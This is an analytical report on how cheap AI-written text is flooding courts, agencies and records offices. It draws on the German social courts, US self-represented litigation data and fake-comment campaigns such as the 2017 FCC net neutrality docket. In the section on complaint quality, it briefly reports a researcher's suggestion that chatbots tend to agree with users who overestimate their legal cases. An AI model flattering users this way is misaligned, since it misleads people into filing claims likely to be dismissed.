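# Protecting public institutions from floods of machine-generated submissions

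## Why cheap writing strains bodies that must read what they receive

Courts, regulators, patent offices, research funders and freedom-of-information offices spend much of their time on what people send them. A submission is anything they receive and must process, such as a comment on a draft rule, a legal claim, a complaint, a grant application or a request for records. Writing one used to take an evening's work or a lawyer's help, and that effort unintentionally kept the numbers down. Large language models, the software behind ChatGPT and its rivals, now produce a competent draft in seconds. A machine-generated submission is one that software wrote entirely or mostly, regardless of who sent it or why. The sender may be running a fraud, or may be a pensioner who finds official letters hard to write.

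*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) describes friction, meaning the time, money and trouble of filing, as an implicit filter that keeps participation within what staff can read. Activists did not need advanced tools to overwhelm that filter after the 2020 US election. They sent local offices so many records requests that places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. One person can do the same with a language model, and thousands of people using language models can do it by accident.

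### Why a court cannot close its inbox

In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking stories. By then it had received 700 legitimate submissions and 500 machine-written ones, its editor, Neil Clarke, said in a radio interview (WDIY, *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories*, 2023). He had considered remedies, but found detectors unreliable and thought that charging writers to submit would lose too many legitimate authors (Axios, *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories*, 2023). The magazine later reopened with a method of separating human from machine stories that it considers adequate, according to the security writer Bruce Schneier in *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*. While it was closed, writers lost a market but had no legal complaint, because nobody has a right to have a magazine read a story.

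US federal agencies make many of their binding rules by notice and comment, a procedure in which the agency publishes a proposed rule and must consider the relevant comments it receives. This duty comes from section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives), which lets an agency issue its rule only "After consideration of the relevant matter presented". Courts have read those words to mean that the agency must consider and answer any comment that raises a significant issue, according to *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. If an agency ignores a well-supported objection, a court can strike down the whole rule.

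The procedure has exceptions, including military and foreign affairs and cases where the agency shows good cause to skip it. The duty to answer applies to issues rather than individual letters, so one paragraph can answer ten thousand letters that make the same point. But a person or software still has to go through all the letters to find any that make a different point.

Courts have even less freedom to refuse submissions. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure forbid a clerk to refuse a paper solely because its form is wrong (Justia, *Rule 5*). New York's equivalent, *Section 202.5 Papers filed in court* (New York State Courts), lets clerks refuse papers only on listed grounds, such as a missing index number, a missing signature or the wrong court, unless a statute, another rule or a court order provides otherwise. A judge must decide whether a claim is hopeless, and by then it is already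 in the queue.

Offices that handle information requests have legal deadlines. Section 10 of the UK Freedom of Information Act, in *Part I Access to information held by public authorities*, requires an authority to comply promptly and no later than the twentieth working day. The authority may refuse some requests, and Newham Council's *Responding to your request* lists those that would cost more than £450 to answer and those that are vexatious or repeated. But staff must still write refusals on time, because guidance from the ICO, the UK regulator for information rights, requires a written response within the time limit in all cases. That limit runs from the day the organisation receives the request, even if the request takes a week to reach the right desk. US agencies have 20 working days to decide on a request, or 30 in unusual circumstances, as a federal appeals court explained in 2013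 in *Citizens for Resp. and Ethics v. FEC*. If an agency misses the deadline, the requester can go to court without first using the agency's own appeal process, so an agency that falls behind risks lawsuits as well as a backlog.

### The filing model

Economists have a simple account of who files. A person files when the benefit they expect is greater than the cost of filing. Written out, with p for the chance of success, B for what success is worth and c for the cost, the condition is:

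p × B > c

Making a submission to a public body involves more than paying a fee. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses a standard division of the burden into learning costs (working out the rules and whether one qualifies), compliance costs (forms, documents, deadlines and legal prose) and psychological costs (the strain of dealing with an office repeatedly). Language models can reduce all three. The drop in the price of legal writing and reading is the easiest to measure. *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (Arbel, 2025) cites a comparison in which a junior lawyer's review of a contract cost $74.26 on average and a model's cost 25 cents.

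Suppose preparing a claim at a small tribunal costs $200 in time and trouble. A tenant whose landlord wrongly kept a $300 deposit has a 60% chance of winning, so the claim is worth $180 and the tenant doesn't file. A speculator with a 2% chance of winning $5,000 has a claim worth $100 and doesn't file either. If AI cuts the cost to $50, both file. A claim's merit affects the decision to file only through the chance of winning, and a large enough prize makes up for a very small chance.

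Few people calculate like this, since stigma, habit and confusion also affect what they do, but Schmitz and colleagues argue that the model often describes whole populations well. For instance, when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%.

Large numbers of both kinds of filer could turn to the courts. Arbel cites estimates that 120 million legal problems go unresolved in the United States each year and that low-income Americans get little or no legal help with 92% of theirs, but warns that such figures are notoriously unreliable. Many of these people never weigh the costs of suing because they do not know, for example, that the law makes their landlord responsible for a mouldy basement, which a chatbot can tell them. Friction also deters firms that buy old consumer debts, which seldom find it worth suing over less than $500, and often not over less than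 $1,000. Cheaper filing would lead to those suits too. Arbel expects a boom in litigation but declines to predict the balance between good claims and abusive ones, and notes that some defendants may respond by settling earlier or by obeying the law in the first place.

Effort also helped readers judge applications, because people who took trouble over them tended to have something to offer. Readers learned to use polish as a clue. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) measured the loss of that clue on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs. Employers were willing to pay more for workers who tailored their applications before language models arrived, but not afterwards. The study also simulated a market in which employers could learn nothing about ability from written applications. In that simulation, workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often, and those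 in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

That result comes from a simulation of an extreme case, in a market where employers choose whom they like. It applies best to research funders, who also pick the strongest applicants, and poorly to a benefits office, which has to decide whether a person qualifies, regardless of how well they write. There, the old barriers screened people by who filed anyway and who gave up, and often kept out the wrong people. Arbel concedes that barriers to court stop many important cases along with the weak ones, and probably fall hardest on the poor.

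### The load formula

Whether a given rise in filing matters depends on the staff available to read it:

hours needed = submissions × minutes per submission ÷ 60

If the work requires more staff hours than are available, the backlog grows by the difference each month until something changes. Courts already plan this way. The Judicial Council of California's *Research and data* describes a method that uses the number of filings of each type in a year, a "caseweight" for the time each type takes, and the working time one judge or staff member has in a year.

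A flood can raise either of the first two numbers. Quantitative flooding is a surge in the number of submissions that strains the body receiving them. Qualitative flooding is a surge in the length or complexity of submissions, which raises the minutes each one takes to read. Schmitz and colleagues, who drew the distinction while collecting 84 suspected floods, point out that a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. For example, a limit on how often a person may file does not shorten a 400-page complaint.

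Qualitative flooding is also harder to notice. Courts count filings as they arrive, but caseweights come from past studies of how long the work took. The Judicial Council approved a set for judges in September 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. Those weights cannot reflect longer filings until someone times the work again.

Overload does damage beyond delay. Arbel cites Bert Huang's finding that a surge in administrative cases led appeal judges to examine ordinary civil appeals less closely. He worries more that judges will adjust what he calls "legal thermostats", raising fees, standards of proof and the detail required in claims until staff can handle the caseload. One study found that two US Supreme Court rulings requiring more detailed claims, in 2007 and 2009, had little effect on filing except among people without lawyers. Tighter rules could therefore hurt the people whom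 AI helps to bring cases.

### Four kinds of submission

"Spam" and "bots" are loose words for the surplus, and they cover four different things.

A mass comment campaign is an organised effort to get many people to send identical or similar comments. It is legal, and the people who sign often mean what they say. Experts who attached statements to the ACUS recommendation disagree about how much weight these comments deserve. Richard Pierce holds that a comment saying only "for" or "against" is worthless to an agency, because rulemaking is not a vote. Nina Mendelson agrees that agencies should not decide by counting comments, but she points to rules that depend on values, such as one on accessible bathrooms, where the views of wheelchair users are directly relevant. The statute supports her position, since it allows people to submit "data, views, or arguments".

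Text is machine-written if a machine composed the words, even if a person supplied the facts. In 2021, before ordinary people used chatbots to write their letters, ACUS judged that such comments probably had limited value to agencies, or at least a different value. That judgment fits badly when the facts come from the sender. A sacked worker who gives a chatbot the dates and payslips supplies the same evidence as one who gives them to a solicitor. Schneier makes a similar comparison with the rich, who have always been able to hire writers.

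A falsely attributed comment is filed under the name of someone who did not send or approve it. A person can forge one by hand. It wrongs the person named, may be a crime, and misleads an agency most when the author's identity matters, such as when the supposed author lives beside a proposed pipeline.

The extreme case of repeat filing is what courts call a vexatious litigant, someone who brings large numbers of meritless claims. The person is entitled to file each one, but together they can swamp a court. Schmitz and colleagues observe that the cost of filing has so far kept such people rare enough for courts to deal with them one at a time.

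A single submission can be several of these at once, as when a campaign uses software to vary the wording and files the results under stolen names. But a remedy for one problem can miss the others. An identity check stops submissions under stolen names but does not, by itself, stop a person from filing 200 times a month under their own. Even a perfect detector of machine text would flag the sacked worker's submission and pass a handwritten forgery.

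### An example office and three tests

The following office is invented, with round numbers so that the effect of each remedy is easy to work out. It has 1,000 hours of reading time a month and spends 30 minutes on each submission, so it can handle 2,000 a month. Before AI made writing easier, it received 1,500 a month, all genuine and each from a different person.

| Who sends them | Submissions a month | Reading hours |
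|---|---|---|
| Genuine filers from before | 1,500 | 750 |
| Genuine new claimants, helped by AI | 1,000 | 500 |
| 20 heavy filers, 200 each | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Senders using false names | 1,000 | 500 |
| Total | 7,500 | 3,750 |

The office now needs almost four times the hours it has, and its backlog grows by 5,500 submissions a month. Twenty people account for more than half the load. Without the heavy filers and false names, 2,500 genuine submissions would remain, requiring 1,250 hours, which is 250 more than the office has. To keep up, it would have to add staff or cut its reading time to 24 minutes per submission. Longer submissions could also have overloaded the office without any new filers, since the original 1,500 would take 1,125 hours at 45 minutes each.

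A rationing tool is any rule or device that limits what enters the queue, such as a cap, a fee, an identity check or a computing puzzle. The three tests for any remedy, including software that helps staff read, are how much unwanted load it removes, how many legitimate filers it loses, and who those filers are. A legitimate filer is someone with a real matter of their own, even if they used AI or would lose.

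Total hours saved is a poor substitute for these tests. Suppose one remedy blocks the 1,000 submissions under false names, and another introduces a form so laborious that the 1,000 new claimants give up. Each takes 500 hours off the queue, but only the first does so by removing unwanted load. Heavy filers are less clear-cut because some of their submissions may have merit, so the office has to decide how many to read. Even if it accepted ten submissions a month from each of the 20 heavy filers, they would take up 100 hours instead of 2,000.

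The third test matters because the same number of wrongly rejected filers can be spread across the public or concentrated in one group. Suppose an identity check turns away 250 of the 2,500 genuine filers. If they are a random tenth, the office has missed some cases it should have heard. If nearly all of them lack a passport or a smartphone, the office has shut out almost all of one group, but its monthly figures will be the same as in the first case.

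## How far submissions have grown, and how much is due to AI

Real institutions count the claims they receive, but unlike the invented office, they rarely know whether software wrote a claim, and nobody records whether the claimant would have filed without it. Researchers have therefore relied on officials' accounts of what has changed and on analysis of published court records.

### A survey of 84 suspected floods

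The widest search is the one by Schmitz and colleagues. They looked at 12 countries, from Brazil to Estonia, and at the same 13 areas of government in each, including benefits, tax, courts and information requests. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services that AI use might be straining. Further model calls gathered evidence on 2,210 of these and reviewed it sceptically, and the first author then decided which cases to keep. He kept 84, in 11 jurisdictions. Each had to meet three criteria:

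1. There is a plausible and specific way for AI to make filing cheaper, such as drafting a complaint that the user can submit online.
2. Official statements or another good source show a change in demand that this mechanism could cause. A rising count is not enough by itself.
3. The affected body, or a reputable outside source, attributes the change to AI.

The third criterion removed the most candidates. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Courts and legal services accounted for 19 cases, more than any other area.

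The survey classed 50 cases (60%) as quantitative flooding and 76 (90%) as qualitative, with 42 counted as both. Only eight therefore involved extra submissions without extra length or complexity. Part of that imbalance may arise because officials can easily notice a long complaint in a chatbot's style but can't tell whether AI filled in a short online form. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

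Although the paper is about "agentic" flooding, it found no sign of software that navigates government websites and files submissions by itself. In 87% of cases, a language model supplied the text and a person did the rest. Most of these people seemed to be acting in good faith. The exceptions included Brazilians who claimed disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and organised campaigns that challenged voters' registrations in the United States.

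The survey cannot show how common floods are, because it collected only positive cases, and it explicitly does not claim that AI caused the surges. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and some of the plotted series start rising before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The survey does argue that any other explanation would require many officials in different countries to have made the same mistake independently. But those officials have all read the same news about AI, so their judgments are less independent than they look.

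### The German social courts

Germany's social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance, are among the more severe cases in the survey. Some letters to them ran to more than 4,000 pages. Urgent applications in one state, North Rhine-Westphalia, rose 55% in 2025, and AI is only part of the explanation, according to the judges' association NRV (2026). Schmitz and colleagues present the figure more broadly, as a rise in caseload that some of these courts largely attribute to AI.

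An urgent application asks a judge for a provisional order, for instance to keep benefits coming until the main case is over. At the Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen, an urgent application took about 0.8 months in 2025 and an ordinary suit 12.5 months, according to the court's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026). The number of ordinary suits has grown much less than the number of urgent applications. In North Rhine-Westphalia, ordinary suits rose from 60,671 to 66,308 (Justiz NRW, *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten*, 2026).

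Saxony, Hesse, Berlin and Brandenburg also reported increases (Medienservice Sachsen, *Steigende Verfahrenszahlen an den Gerichten der Sächsischen Sozialgerichtsbarkeit*; Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen, annual report, 2026; Landessozialgericht Berlin-Brandenburg, *Bilanz 2025*, 2026). The fullest figures for 2026 cover disputes with job centres, the offices that pay basic income support. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) takes them from two claimants' groups and a lawyers' association.

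| Where and when | What the figure covers | Change on a year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Rhine-Westphalia, 2025 | Urgent applications | +55% | NRV |
| North Rhine-Westphalia, 2025 | Ordinary suits | +9.3% | Justiz NRW |
| Saxony, 2025 | Suits and urgent applications | +8.2% | Medienservice Sachsen |
| Hesse, 2025 | All cases | almost +20% | Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen |
| Berlin, 2025 | All cases | +15.6% | Landessozialgericht Berlin-Brandenburg |
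| Germany, January to July 2026 | Suits against job centres | about +19% | Sell |
| Germany, January to July 2026 | Urgent applications against job centres | +125% | Sell |

These increases follow a long decline. North Rhine-Westphalia's social courts received 89,384 suits in 2018, a third more than in 2025. New cases across Germany fell by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024, according to the welfare association VdK (2026), although disputes between hospitals and health insurers pushed up the totals for 2018 and 2019. The courts have therefore handled more suits in the past than they do now, though the number of judges may have been different and the letters may have been shorter.

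Many judges attribute the growth to AI. The president of the Federal Social Court warned in an interview with Rath (2026), *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, that AI-driven urgent applications could block the courts. ntv's *KI-Anträge sorgen für Klagewelle am Sozialgericht* (2026) reported that a northern social court, where urgent cases had more than doubled in a year, also pointed to AI. The president of the Duisburg court wrote in Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) that much suggests AI was largely responsible for the jump there in late 2025. His court was coping, however, as its backlog grew by only 4.4% and the average case took 13.65 months, down from 14.8.

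These assessments rest on experience, because nobody has to declare that a chatbot wrote their letter. The Gelsenkirchen court says this about its own estimates, which are highest for income support cases without a lawyer. When members of the Bundestag asked about AI-written filings in Germany's other courts, the federal government said it had no concrete findings of an increase.

The rise may also have causes other than AI. The groups quoted by Sell say that job centres have become much harsher, and taz described in November 2026 how a father lost payments for his children under the stricter scheme that replaced the old basic benefit. Hesse's courts cite living costs and the economy. The steep rise in urgent applications is consistent with either explanation, because a chatbot may advise people to add one to every suit, but people whose payments have stopped also cannot wait a year for a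 judgment. Estimating how much of the rise is due to each would require knowing how many adverse decisions job centres issued and how many of those were challenged.

### People without lawyers in US federal courts

American federal courts publish much better records. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million civil cases since 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. For almost two decades, self-represented litigants (people without a lawyer) accounted for about 11% of filings. Their share was still 11.4% in the 2023 fiscal year, which ended that September, but rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025.

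Such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Almost all the growth came from people who brought suits, while the number who defended themselves alone fell slightly. Cases with lawyers did not decline, so people who dropped their lawyers to save money probably explain little of the increase. Shah and Levy cannot rule out some switching, since new clients could have replaced the ones who left.

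To see which cases grew, they divided 86 case types into two groups by how often people had represented themselves before 2022. The "simple" group includes civil rights, foreclosure and job discrimination, and the "complex" group includes patents, product liability and insurance. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely moved in the complex one. The courts publish standard complaint forms for case types that make up 63% of the simple cases and none of the complex ones, so the growth was in cases where drafting is a large part of the work.

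In one unusual example, self-represented cases in Vermont's federal court rose from about 45 a year before 2022 to 1,121 in 2024, a 25-fold increase. Nearly all the new cases came from immigrants with real applications that had waited for months or years, who wanted a judge to order the immigration service to decide them. They had shared instructions online, and one widely read post described drafting the claim with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it.

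The cases also became busier. A court's docket lists everything that happens in a case, including motions, replies, orders and hearing dates. Shah and Levy counted the docket entries for self-represented cases in their first 180 days, using the 54 of 94 district courts with full data. By the second quarter of 2025, the total per court was 158% above its pre-AI average. Entries per case had risen by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. The rest of the increase came from the number of cases, which must have grown by about 87% (1.87 × 1.38 ≈ 2.58).

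That makes the federal courts an example of both kinds of flooding, but docket entries are only a rough measure of workload, because a scheduling order and a 90-page motion each count as one. Entries also rose by 23% in cases with lawyers, who have language models too. The courts have kept pace so far, in that the share of self-represented cases that finish within 180 days is about the same as before the pandemic.

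Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026, through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged then rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and by people without them. It comes from a public archive of documents that lawyers, journalists and researchers have downloaded, in which self-represented cases are scarce. The rate of AI use among people without lawyers could therefore well be higher than 18%.

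None of this proves that AI caused the extra suits, and Shah and Levy do not claim it does. A causal study needs a comparison group, such as districts where people could not use chatbots. But each model became available to everyone with an internet connection at the same time, so the only available comparison is with earlier years. Shah and Levy argue that the share had held steady through a recession and several waves of litigation, then rose when AI would be expected to raise it, in the kinds of case where that would be expected, and in nearly every state. Filings in 2025 exceeded the highest earlier year in all but six states, which makes a local cause unlikely, though another national cause remains possible.

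### Whether the new cases are weaker

Shah and Levy found little sign that the average claim got worse, which should happen if easier drafting brings in claims that people would once have dropped. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed 63%, compared with about 60% before AI. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and wins stayed below 1%.

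Cohen-Sasson, in *The New Pro Se*, found a very similar rise in self-representation but was more pessimistic about quality. (His *Artificial Access to Justice* (2026) presents the same work with the same abstract, so it does not count as a further study.) He collected 12,842 self-represented complaints from the two categories with the largest increases, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. He scored each for three traits of AI prose: sentences of even length, a varied vocabulary, and words that language models overuse. Among complaints written freely rather than on a court form, the share with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release.

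The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words against 4.4 in the others. They did worse in court:

| Freely written complaints filed after ChatGPT's release | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, where there was a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |
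| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |

The difference in wins means little because only 47 flagged cases reached a clear judgment, and about three of those plaintiffs won. The difference in dismissals is large enough to take seriously. Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots supply citations more readily than the specific facts a federal complaint needs, and that they tend to agree with users who overestimate the strength of their cases.

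The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Shah and Levy compare all self-represented cases before and after AI, while Cohen-Sasson compares flagged and unflagged complaints from the same period. If 14% of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, the overall rate rises by about one point, which would be hard to notice in Shah and Levy's figures.

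Timing may also exaggerate Cohen-Sasson's gap. He could study only cases that had ended, and the flagged complaints are newer on average because AI-like writing became more common every year. Recent cases that have already ended have often ended badly, since a judge can dismiss a hopeless claim in weeks while a promising one goes on for years. Shah and Levy dealt with this problem by giving every case the same 180 days to finish. Cohen-Sasson did not use a fixed window and warns that many recent cases are still pending. His flag also detects only visible AI prose, so it would usually miss a careful user who asks a chatbot for advice and then writes in their own words. The flagged group may therefore contain the least careful users.

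The success rate of suits in Saxony's social courts is a rare German measure of the quality of submissions. Claimants won 21.2% of the suits decided in 2025, down from 23.4% in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen. But the rate had already fallen from 26.3% in 2022, while new cases were still declining, and many of the suits decided in 2025 must have begun before the surge.

### Objections to the AI explanation

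The most detailed criticism of Shah and Levy is Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. It argues that they overlooked financial hardship and politics. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and cannot afford lawyers. The largest annual jump in self-represented filings also came in 2025, when the Trump administration was withdrawing from enforcement. The federal consumer protection bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions by that October, and the Justice Department's civil rights division had lost 70% of its lawyers. Cheated consumers and mistreated workers may have sued because the government no longer sued on their behalf.

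The debt argument fits the data poorly. People whose creditors sue them are defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Hardship should also have raised the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which lets people who show they cannot afford the filing fee sue without paying it. Cohen-Sasson found that this share fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Applied to his quarterly averages, those rates imply that about three-quarters of the additional suits came from people without a waiver, who would normally owe the $405 fee.

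The enforcement argument is stronger. It cannot explain the rise in 2024, but more than half of the total increase came in the 2025 fiscal year, and a retreat by federal agencies would show up in civil rights and consumer cases. Nobody has yet separated the effect of that retreat from the effect of better chatbots.

The response also criticizes the detector, Pangram, pointing out that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for it did not cover legal text, and that detectors in general wrongly flag people who write English as a second language and miss paraphrased AI text. Only one of the 800 older complaints was flagged, which largely answers the worry about false positives in this sample, and missed AI text would mean that the true share is above 18%. The response also mistakenly says that self-represented litigants filed all 1,600 complaints. Its objection to Shah and Levy's tone is fairer, because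 they repeatedly call these cases a burden although their own figures show fewer losses and more settlements.

The closest thing to a reply is in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, where Shah says the results are "overwhelmingly only really consistent with a general-purpose technology". Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts answers that no study has shown that people filed suits they would not otherwise have filed. He notes that self-represented filings also grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. They have now grown several times as much over a similar period, so a weak economy could explain some of the rise but probably not most of it.

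### New claimants and abuse

No study divides the growth into good claims and bad ones, but the American figures allow a rough estimate. By mid-2025, about 2,000 more self-represented cases per quarter were ending within 180 days than before AI. About 500 of these extra cases ended in settlement and about 1,300 in dismissal. A settlement usually means the plaintiff got something, although defendants sometimes pay to end a weak claim. So perhaps a quarter of the extra cases that ended early brought the plaintiff some result. Plaintiffs did a little better in Germany, where about a third of the suits against job centres that finished in 2025 led the office to correct its decision at least in part, according to Sell.

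The dismissed cases are harder to judge, because court statistics do not separate those that had no merit from those that had merit the plaintiff did not know how to present. A defence lawyer described a case of the second kind to Law360 Pulse. The plaintiff filed five or six very long complaints, apparently with AI, and the judge dismissed the case, but the defence lawyer thought she would have recovered something if she had had a lawyer.

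Deliberate abuse seems to account for a small share of filings. An early analysis by Shah and Levy, based only on surnames, suggests that repeat filing has increased, but much less than filing by new people. Cohen-Sasson's figures on first appearances agree, although his sample would miss a person's earlier suits in other kinds of case. A few vexatious litigants can still take up much of a judge's time until a court order stops them.

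Most of the growth in the federal courts therefore seems to come from ordinary people bringing their own disputes, which are often weak or badly argued. AI is probably the largest reason so many more of them now file, but the data don't show how many would have filed anyway because of debt, harsher officials or absent regulators. Cohen-Sasson proposes surveying litigants and having experts assess the merit of a sample of complaints. This would separate the hopeless claims from the badly presented ones, and researchers could also use the surveys to ask people whether they would have filed without a chatbot.

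## Mass and fabricated comments in rulemaking

A court can usually assume that the person named on a claim filed it. An agency has less reason to assume this about comments on a draft rule, because a comment is free to send and doesn't commit the named person to anything. The largest known abuse of the comment process happened in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released.

### The 2017 net neutrality docket

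That year the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. The rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The docket, meaning the public file of a rulemaking, took in more than 22 million comments. By comparison, Regulations.gov, the comment website that more than 200 other agencies use, had published 19.77 million comments on all its rulemaking dockets by November 2026, according to Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*

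New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated the comments and reported in May 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Tali Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press, 2021).

| Who sent the fake comments | Number | Position on repeal | Names on the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms working for Broadband for America | over 8.5 million | For | Real people's, copied from lists |
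| A 19-year-old student in California | over 7.7 million | Against | Invented |
| Unknown | over 1.6 million | Against | Fake, many with addresses outside the US |

Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T, Comcast and the main trade associations, spent $4.2 million on the campaign, or just under 50 cents per fake comment. According to its internal documents, the aim was to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The group hired lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details for marketing. These firms copied names and addresses they already held and claimed the people had agreed to take part. One firm used details that had leaked in a data breach. The student worked alone, with software that filed comments automatically, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*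 (2021).

Some of the fraud came to light because real people found their names on comments they had not sent. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) quotes a letter in which victims asked Pai to investigate. One comment carried the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, who had died seven years earlier. To find who was responsible, James's office obtained tens of thousands of internal emails, along with bank records, invoices and hundreds of millions of data records, according to the report's introduction, reproduced in beSpacific's *Fake Comments* (2021). FCC staff reading the comments had none of this material. The student's comments were harder to expose through complaints because the names on them were invented. James's office published its findings almost four years after the comments were submitted, long after the repeal.

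Three of the lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed in 2021 to pay $4.4 million and change how they run such campaigns. Fluent alone was responsible for about 4.8 million of the fake comments, according to Insurance Journal (2023), which also reported later settlements of $30,000 with Lead ID and $85,000 with Ifficient. The 2021 fines slightly exceeded what the industry had spent on the FCC campaign. But Fluent and React2Media had also sent millions of fake comments and messages in dozens of other campaigns, so the penalty for each fake was small. The broadband companies were not penalised because James's office found no evidence that they had "direct knowledge of fraud", though it criticised the organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role.

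### The South Coast air district

Newer campaign software can word every message differently, which makes a batch harder to recognise. That possibility drew attention to a June 2025 vote by the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. The board voted 7–5 against rules that would have put a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. District staff had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths.

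*AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology, reports that the board received more than 20,000 emails opposing this item through CiviClick, a Washington company. Items on the board's agenda usually attract fewer than ten comments. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility, but he did not answer questions about who paid.

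The emails made staff suspicious. One thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff then contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three knew nothing about one.

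Five replies, three of them denials, are too few to show how many of the 20,000 emails were fake. Even if the five had been a random sample of all the senders, the true share who knew nothing could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were not a random sample, because 167 people never answered, and someone alarmed to hear of a letter in their name may be more likely to reply than someone who sent one and forgot about it. Among the 172, the number who knew nothing could be as low as 3 or as high as 170. The three who denied writing may also have been mistaken, since a person might click a button on a campaign page and not remember it as writing to the air district.

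The district would need about 100 replies for an estimate accurate to within ten percentage points. At the same response rate, staff would have to contact about 3,400 people, and they would still hear only from those who chose to answer. They would learn more by telephoning a smaller random sample until most of the people in it responded. The district says it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

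CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies using AI in this campaign, although he confirms that the company sells AI tools for personalising messages. The district has not established that AI wrote the emails. Clevinger says the company contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates, so 20,000 emails would be a response rate of about 4%. That rate is believable, but it does not show that the people named had agreed. Consent matters more than whether AI was used, since the 2017 fraud was carried out without chatbots.

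Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate possible fraud. Neither had opened a formal investigation when Takemura wrote about the case after the board's March 2026 meeting. By then, the board had sent the rules back to a committee without setting a date to reconsider them.

Agency officials told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink says so too, but he made the claim in a sponsored article that advertised the campaign. The board was also under other pressure. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, the federal prosecutor for the area had threatened to sue, and about 250 people joined the meeting to argue for one side or the other. The public record doesn't show whether the vote would have gone the other way without the emails.

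Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, also sent through CiviClick, and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people named on comments against air-quality rules told the San Francisco Chronicle they had never sent any. Ohio has received seemingly fake comments against renewable energy, under the names of people who had not authorised them or who do not appear to exist. Regulators there have done little about it, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026). All these cases concern energy or air pollution, where companies have a lot of money at stake and local officials seldom receive much mail.

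### What a large number of comments is worth

Marcum and Paine, who have both handled public comments in federal jobs, note that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider the volume of comments. They warn that a high total can hide the few comments with information that would improve a rule. Stuart Shapiro, a former official at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal rulemaking for the White House, said in Stat News' *Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative* (2026) that no administration would let the totals affect its final decision. The FCC's decision is consistent with that view, since the commission went ahead with the repeal although more of the fake comments opposed it (about 9.3 million) than supported it (8.5 million).

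The South Coast board's members are elected or appointed officials who decide by voting, and a local politician may reasonably care what 20,000 residents want. Forged messages can therefore do more harm there than in a federal docket.

Totals also matter because journalists report them. In July 2026 the American Institute of Physics reported that an OMB proposal to give political appointees more control over research grants had received 496,769 comments (McKenzie 2026), and the New York Times and others reported about half a million. Very large dockets have become more common, and they account for much of the growth in commenting. Regulations.gov published an average of 279,000 rulemaking comments a year from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025, so the growth began well before chatbots.

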